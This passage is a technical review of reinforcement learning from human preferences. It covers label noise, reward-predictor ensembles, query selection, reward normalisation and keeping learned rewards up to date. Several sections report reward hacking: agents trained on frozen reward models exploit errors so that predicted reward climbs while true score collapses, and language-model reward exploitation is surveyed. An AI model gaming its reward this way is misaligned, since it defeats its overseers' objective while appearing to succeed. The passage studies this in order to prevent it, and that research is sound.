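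RIME goes further and edits the data. At each training step, it drops labels to which the current predictor assigns too low a probability, using a threshold that loosens when losses fluctuate. If the predictor gives the recorded answer a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label. A poor predictor could cause correct labels to be dropped or reversed, so Cheng and colleagues first train it to match the exploration bonus that guided the agent before any queries. With 500 labels, RIME's return on Walker still fell from 909 at a 10% error rate to 493 at 30%. Doubling the number of labels to 1,000 raised the return at the 30% error rate to 741.

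Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the one-legged Hopper robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a hand-written reward function, yet RIME learned consecutive flips from 100 answers. These disagreements may not all be errors, because the reward function was an expert's formula of the kind that OpenAI had found to produce a less elegant flip. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), a study of drone acrobatics, similarly found that hand-crafted rewards agreed with human judgment only 60.7% of the time. Random answers are wrong half the time, so people would have to answer 80% of queries at random to get 40% wrong. More probably, they cared about things the formula leaves out, which an allowance for random slips is not designed to handle.

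### Three predictors from one set of answers

Even when every answer is correct, the answers leave the reward of many situations undetermined, and a single network's predictions don't show which situations these are. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three predictors in most experiments. Each one is trained on its own resample of the database D, made by drawing |D| comparisons at random with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times in a resample and others not at all. The three networks should give similar predictions where the answers determine the reward, and may differ elsewhere.

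Each predictor also has a validation set, a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of the data that it does not train on. The chance that a given comparison is never picked in |D| draws with replacement is (1 − 1/|D|) to the power |D|, which is also very close to 1/e. The validation set is therefore probably the comparisons left out of the predictor's resample, although the paper doesn't state this explicitly. With 700 labels, each predictor would train on about 440 different comparisons and keep about 260 for validation.

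An ℓ2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared network weights to the loss, which discourages the network from memorising individual answers. The training procedure adjusts this multiple to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. It raises the multiple when the ratio is above that range, which suggests memorisation, and lowers it when the ratio is below, which suggests that the network could safely fit the data more closely. In Ibarz and colleagues' version, the multiple starts at 0.0001 and changes by 0.1% per learning step. The Atari predictors also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

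The method normalises each predictor's output separately, then averages the three to get the agent's reward. Suppose one predictor gives two steps rewards of 10 and −10, while the other two give them −1 and 1. Without normalisation, the averages are 2.7 and −2.7, so the first step ranks higher even though two of the three predictors prefer the second. If each predictor's rewards are first scaled to 1 and −1, the averages are −0.33 and 0.33, which matches the majority's ranking. The average doesn't show how much the predictors disagree, so a reward on which they differ can count as much as one on which they agree. The 2017 method uses disagreement only to choose queries.

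### Asking where the predictors disagree

Disagreement sampling works as follows.

1. The selection routine draws ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as the human will see.
2. For each pair, every predictor calculates the probability that the human will prefer the first clip.
3. The routine computes the variance of these probabilities across the ensemble.
4. The pairs with the highest variance go to the human.

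If the three predictions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair of clips and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another, both pairs have an average of 0.5, but the variance is 0.107 for the first and zero for the second. A clear answer on the first pair will count against at least one predictor, while all three predictors agree that the clips in the second pair are about equally good. Entropy sampling, a common alternative, selects pairs for which a prediction is close to 0.5. Applied to the average, it would rank these two pairs equally, although the ensemble is likely to learn much more from the human's answer on the first.

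Christiano and colleagues call their rule for choosing queries a crude approximation. They write that the choice would ideally depend on the expected value of the information in an answer. Reward predictors can disagree strongly about situations that make no difference to good behaviour, and three networks give only a rough estimate of variance.

The ablations give little support to choosing queries by ensemble disagreement. One arm keeps the ensemble but picks queries at random, and Christiano and colleagues report that on some tasks disagreement sampling did worse than this. A second arm trains a single predictor and also picks queries at random, because a single network gives no disagreement to measure. It differs from the full method in two ways, so the effect of the ensemble is better judged against the first arm, which differs only in having three predictors. A third arm removes the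 ℓ2 penalty and leaves dropout. Christiano and colleagues plot the results of all three arms, but in discussing the ensemble and the penalty they remark only that early experiments had found these additions helpful. The ablations also use an oracle that never errs, so they cannot show whether averaging or regularisation protects against wrong labels.

Ibarz and colleagues tried using an ensemble to select queries in Atari, but it did no better than random selection and slowed the reward updates. They therefore used a single predictor and random clips. Their agents still learned most of the games, so the method can work without an ensemble.

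*B-Pref* reports a benefit on one task, Quadruped, where PEBBLE did better over ten runs with disagreement or entropy sampling than with random queries. Choosing pairs to be as different as possible from one another did not help. The uncertainty-based rules led to higher returns even though they drew more ties from a teacher that could declare them. Entropy sampling's tendency to select evenly matched clips therefore seems to have done little harm there. The two studies differ in tasks, learning algorithms and inputs, so there is no obvious single explanation for their conflicting results.

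Recent work on ranking suggests that noise is part of the answer. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated the ranking of 5 to 25 items, such as school essays, from 5 to 30 comparisons per item. Entropy sampling recovered the order best when the noise in each judgment was at most a third of the spread in quality between items. When the noise rose to two thirds of the spread, a rule that picks the pair most likely to separate the items did better. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that entropy sampling then wastes queries on pairs that look uncertain only because the outcomes are unreliable. Disagreement sampling could have a similar weakness, because a wrong label that is in one predictor's resample and missing from another's may make the two disagree.

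In the same simulations, with moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking. That is three times the 10% rate of random responses assumed in Christiano et al. (2017). But each item in the simulations was compared many times, so errors could average out, whereas a video clip usually appears in only one comparison.

### Putting the disagreement into the reward

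Later methods also use the ensemble's disagreement to adjust the agent's reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) did this for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A much larger reward model replaced the human, and in some runs they flipped 25% of its labels. They trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They did not resample the data, because training on less of it gave worse models.

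In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and returned the one with the highest score. Using the average of the five scores, essentially the 2017 rule, generally worked better than using a single model. But with noisy labels, the true quality of the chosen response began to fall once there were enough candidates. One model's overestimate can raise the average score of a bad response, and a search through thousands of responses will find such cases. Using the lowest of the five scores prevented the decline, as did subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. When Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

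Merk and colleagues do the opposite and add a bonus where the predictors disagree. The two choices fit different situations. Coste and colleagues' reward models never received new labels, so a score they disagreed on stayed uncertain. The drone agent's training continued to collect comparisons, so visiting a state where the predictors disagreed could produce clips whose comparison would resolve the disagreement.

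Disagreement also enters the drone study's preference formula. Each clip has a mean total m and a spread s, calculated from the ensemble's predictions for its steps, and the probability of preferring the first clip is

Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The more the predictors differ, the closer the probability is to one half. This merges the two kinds of uncertainty that the 2017 method keeps apart. If the predictors agreed perfectly, the formula would describe a rater who never errs, and a single wrong label would have an infinite loss. An extra loss term prevents this by holding the average spread near a target value. Before each round of reward training, the method also resets the predictor that does worst on the newest answers, which helps to keep the ensemble diverse.

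With synthetic labels, the full method reached 88.4% of the performance of an agent trained on the hand-written drone reward, compared with 55.2% for a PPO version of the 2017 method. A third of the queries came from disagreement sampling, a third were random, and a third paired new behaviour with old. This comparison does not isolate the effect of query choice. *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, an earlier version of the study, specifies random pairs for every method in a test on a simulated walker, so that test separates the effects of the other components. The new formula raised the best return from the baseline's 719 to 778, and the bonus raised it to 829, while resets lowered it slightly to 815. With three runs per method and standard deviations of 43 to 66 for the modified versions, only the overall gain is reasonably clear.

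The labels in these comparisons contained no mistakes. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a bonus for uncertainty may be less useful when some labels are wrong. They tested RUNE, an earlier method that adds such a bonus to PEBBLE, at five error rates of up to 30%. Averaged over those rates, RUNE scored below plain PEBBLE on all six tasks.

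## Normalising the reward and training the policy while the reward changes

The agent's reward at each step is the ensemble's average, which any reinforcement-learning algorithm can in principle maximise. In practice, training is complicated because the comparisons do not fully determine the reward's numerical range and the reward function keeps changing as new answers arrive.

### The offset and the scale

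Equation 1 depends only on the difference between two clips' totals. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the total of a k-step clip by kc. The two clips in a 2017 comparison always have the same length, so

(R̂¹ + kc) − (R̂² + kc) = R̂¹ − R̂²

and neither the predicted probability nor the loss changes. In the earlier example of two three-step clips, adding 10 to every step turns the totals of 5 and 2 into 35 and 32, and the predicted preference stays at 0.953. No number of answers can determine c.

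Rescaling the rewards, however, does change the predictions. Doubling every reward turns those totals into 10 and 4, which raises the predicted preference to 0.998. If raters really prefer the first clip 95.3% of the time, the average loss rises from 0.19 to 0.29, so their inconsistency fixes the scale. If raters never err, the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow once the predictor orders every pair correctly, and only regularisation or the end of training stops the growth. The scale therefore reflects how noisy the answers are and how strongly the training procedure constrains the network, not how much is at stake in the task.

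Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give the formal version of this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, including its offset and scale. Noiseless comparisons never determine the scale. The proof for noisy comparisons assumes that the rater's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula precisely and that fragments of any length can be compared with each other. For example, the probability that the rater prefers a single step to an empty fragment is the logistic function of the step's reward, so the reward can be calculated from that probability. Skalse and colleagues leave restrictions on fragment length to future work. The 2017 paper compares clips of equal length, and the algebra above shows that such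 comparisons leave the offset undetermined.

### Why early endings make the offset matter

The missing offset does no harm if every episode has the same length, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. It can do harm when behaviour affects the length, as in the earlier maze example. Suppose a hopping robot earns 0.5 per step and the episode ends if it falls. It collects 500 if it stays up for 1,000 steps and 10 if it falls after 20. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step changes these totals to −500 and −10, so falling becomes the better policy. The 2017 method risks this in practice because it shifts the average reward to zero, which gives all below-average behaviour a negative reward.

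Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem because they had already removed variable-length episodes for another reason. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that a life or an episode had ended, so it experienced one continuous game. In every game except Pong, the synthetic oracle counted a penalty at the end of each episode, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

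### Normalisation, and a bug that accuracy did not reveal

Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, which was 1 for the robotics tasks and 0.05 for Atari. Multiplying rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes how training proceeds. The Atari algorithm adds a small bonus for keeping the policy's actions random, and if the rewards double, that bonus becomes half as large relative to them. Christiano and colleagues note that they could have adjusted the bonus and the learning rate instead, but choosing 0.05 let them keep the settings they used with the real game rewards. A game that gave one point on every 400th step and nothing otherwise would have the same standard deviation.

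An uncorrected offset also makes learning harder. The Atari agents discount later rewards by 1% per step, so an extra reward of 1 on every step adds 100 to the value of every situation. The network that estimates values has to learn this offset before it can learn the smaller differences between situations. Ibarz and colleagues kept the target of 0.05, which they had chosen by experiment, and recalculated the normalisation over all the labelled clips every 100,000 steps. They describe the scale as important for stable training.

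A mistake at this stage can be hard to find. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes reimplementing the 2017 method as a side project. Training runs kept failing, and Rahtz took a couple of months to trace the failures to the normalisation of rewards and pixels. Rahtz had normalised the observations for the policy but not for the reward predictor. The predictor's accuracy looked fine throughout. Accuracy measures how often the rater chose the clip with the higher predicted total, so shifting or rescaling all the rewards doesn't change it. The clue was that using the difference between successive frames as input worked much better, because subtraction removed the background.

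Rahtz had a similar problem with dropout. The code switched off different units for the two clips in a pair. After Rahtz corrected it to switch off the same units for both, training failed completely, although accuracy again looked the same. These are one programmer's experiences, but they show that accuracy on comparisons is a poor test of whether a reward can train a policy.

### A2C and TRPO

Policy-gradient methods let the policy act, then make each action more likely if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led to less. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trained the Atari agents, gets the expectation from a critic, which predicts future reward from the current observation. A2C runs 16 copies of the game in parallel for five steps each, updates the policy and the critic from those 80 steps, then discards them and collects new ones.

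Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), used for the robots, collects a batch of experience and searches for the policy change with the largest expected improvement. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities.

Both algorithms are on-policy, meaning they learn only from what the current policy has just done, so nearly all the rewards in an update come from a recent version of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would tolerate a changing reward, and pointed out that policy gradients had already worked in imitation learning with a reward that changes during training. A changing reward still causes problems for the critic, which has been trained to forecast rewards from earlier predictors and takes time to adjust.

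A changing reward can also reduce exploration, because a policy that has become almost deterministic under an early reward rarely tries actions that a later reward would favour. TRPO normally relies on its limit on policy change to prevent this, but that may not be enough when the reward changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore added an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy's actions. They set it to 0.01 on every robotics task except Swimmer, where they used 0.001, and adjusted no other policy-training setting. None of their ablations tests the bonus or the normalisation, so the only support for them is reasoning and Rahtz's experience.

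### An Atari run from start to finish

1. A policy with random weights plays the game, and the rater compares 500 pairs of clips from it.
2. The predictor trains on these answers for 200 passes while the policy waits.
3. The policy starts to learn from the predicted reward, and the rater keeps answering queries about its latest behaviour, at a declining rate.
4. The predictor trains continuously on the most recent 3,000 answers.

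The labelling rate after T frames is roughly proportional to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000), so it falls to half its initial value after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. Many labels are collected early so that the policy has a good predictor from the start, but collection continues because the predictor must also be trained on situations that only a better policy reaches. The robotics runs used a similar schedule and collected 175 of their 700 comparisons from the random policy. The schedule was only approximate with human raters because contractors worked at uneven rates.

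The 3,000-label limit gives new labels enough weight once there are many old ones. In a run with 5,500 labels, the buffer fills after about 10 million of the 50 million steps if labelling keeps to the schedule. By the end, it has dropped 2,500 labels, including all those on the random policy's behaviour. The predictor typically processed one label for every ten steps of play, or about 5 million over the run, so it went over the same few thousand labels more than a thousand times. This repetition is one reason it needed so much regularisation.

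### What the agents learned

With 700 labels, the robotics agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they did significantly better. This was apparently because the labellers were told to prefer an upright robot, which gave the agent useful guidance. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful.

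Results in the Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q\*bert they eventually came close to it but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched it. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels usually did as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse.

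In Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat the one trained on the game's own score. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

Each human-label result comes from a single run, which matters because a success may not repeat. Rahtz found that settings that had trained a dot to move to the centre of a square worked in only one of three repeats. The Q\*bert failure does not mean that people cannot judge the game. Ibarz and colleagues found that a reward learned from human answers missed small differences in Q\*bert, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but tracked the score well over 1,000 steps. Unlike the 2017 agents, theirs started from human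 demonstrations.

For behaviours with no existing reward function, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. The backflip took 900 queries and teaching the Cheetah robot to run on one leg took 800, each in under an hour. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 queries to stay level with other cars for much of an episode, although changes in the background confused it. The evidence for these behaviours is videos rather than scores.

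Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings in feedback would bring diminishing returns.

### What happens when the answers stop

The "no online queries" ablation collected all the synthetic labels at the beginning, from the untrained policy, and performed poorly. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that did not appear in the early clips, and the predictor has learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, which would explain why the predictor learned to penalise losing points but not to reward winning them.

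Even a fully trained reward model can fail once it stops learning. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored as good.

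During normal training, the rater sees clips of behaviour that exploits the reward model as soon as it becomes common, and the rater's answers correct the model. Ibarz and colleagues found that the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but that exploitation persisted only when feedback was frozen. This is the best evidence for collecting answers throughout training, though the experiments covered only nine Atari games and mostly used a synthetic oracle that always recognises bad behaviour.

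In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied when a learned reward can train a new agent. In a simulated running task, they kept the number of comparisons the same and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of queries. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. When the original agent trained for longer, up to 8 million steps in total instead of 1 million, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled agent produces mostly clips of good behaviour, so the comparisons give little guidance about the poor behaviour a new agent starts with.

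The 3,000-label buffer could make this worse because it discards the answers about the untrained policy. But the buffer cannot fully explain the problem, since Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and their frozen models still failed in three games. Ensembles may help. In a small two-room environment, McKinney and colleagues found that fresh agents trained on the average of five predictors always did at least as well as the original agents, while many of those trained on one predictor did far worse. Averaging reduced the spuriously high rewards in places the original agent seldom visited. It made almost no difference to the original agent, so a test like the 2017 ablation, which measures only that agent, would not show this benefit.

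A good final policy is therefore weak evidence that the method has learned a good reward function. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward works only for the agent trained alongside it is better described as a way of learning policies from preferences. This may not matter to someone who wants only the backflip, but it matters to anyone who plans to reuse the reward with a larger network or a better algorithm.

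### Reusing old experience

On-policy methods discard experience after using it. Off-policy methods waste less by keeping it in a replay buffer and learning from it many times, but if they also store the rewards, those rewards go out of date as the reward function changes. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in teams of agents that receive a changing supplementary reward. A step stored in episode 1,000 can be sampled in episode 5,000 with a reward that no longer matches the objective, and the value estimates also lag behind. Changes in the supplementary reward were enough to make training fail, even though it was only about 5% of the size of the main reward.

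Ibarz and colleagues replaced A2C with a version of deep Q-learning (DQN), an off-policy method that estimates the future reward of each possible action. To avoid training on outdated rewards, they stored only observations and actions in the replay buffer and computed the reward with the current reward model whenever the algorithm reused a step. They judged the two algorithms comparably successful, so the approach does not require the policy-gradient methods that Christiano et al. preferred in 2017.

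*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, and recalculated every stored reward after each update of the predictor. On a simulated four-legged robot with 1,400 queries, this relabelling significantly improved performance. On three walking and running tasks, the full method with 1,400 queries matched an agent trained on the true reward. The paper also tested a version of the 2017 method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO that limits policy changes by clipping the objective. Even with up to 2,100 queries, this version did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

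Part of PEBBLE's advantage came from letting the agent explore before the first query. *B-Pref* let both methods explore first, and PEBBLE still did better in most environments. Lee and colleagues also taught the Hopper robot to backflip with 50 queries instead of 900, again with the researchers as raters. Relabelling is still in use. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) applies it to a DQN agent that learns from a language model's preferences.

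### Keeping the reward up to date in 2025 and 2026

Language-model training often freezes the reward model before reinforcement learning begins, as in the 2017 ablation. Recent methods update the reward model during training but try to avoid collecting new human answers. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model to score the policy's latest responses and estimate the average score for each prompt. The reward model's next update treats responses clearly above that average as good examples and those clearly below it as bad ones. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the policy's win rate on one chat benchmark rose from 30.2% to 33.9%.

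Huang, Xia and colleagues (*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, 2026) update a small part of the reward model in every round and feed it the policy's internal activations. For each prompt, they treat the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. The method raised the win rate on a dialogue benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%, with little extra computation.

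In both methods the new labels come from the reward model's own scores. If a response gets a high score by exploiting an error, it will presumably be used as a good example in the update, whereas a human rater in the 2017 procedure could reject it. The benchmark gains show that self-training can improve a reward model that is mostly right, but not that it closes loopholes of the kind Ibarz and colleagues found.

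Fixed reward models raise similar concerns in video generation. *CoRe* (2026) attributes their failure to a lack of supervision on the new kinds of samples that the generator produces as it is optimised, so it continually refits the reward model on the generator's current samples. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) supports joint updating in general but warns that the policy and its evaluator may converge on a less visible form of exploitation. It describes adversarial methods that train the evaluator specifically against the policy's latest exploits.

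Other work keeps an outside source of preferences. *RLAF* (2025) replaces the rater with an automaton, a formal description of the task that can rank trajectories. One version learns the reward once, which takes less work, and the other repeats the comparisons as the policy changes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a hand-written reward and uses preferences only to learn a correction. After two updates, this method did much better than every alternative in all its test environments except traffic control, where it tied with a method that learns the reward online from preferences. Starting from a rough hand-written reward can therefore avoid many of the early queries that the 2017 method uses on a random policy.

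Assmus and colleagues remove the reward model. In each round, their algorithm collects new clips and asks for several judgments of each pair. It applies the inverse of the logistic function to the share of judgments favouring the first clip to estimate how much better that clip is, then uses this estimate directly to weight the change to the policy. This avoids having to normalise a learned reward or keep it up to date, but each pair needs several judgments, where the 2017 method needed one.
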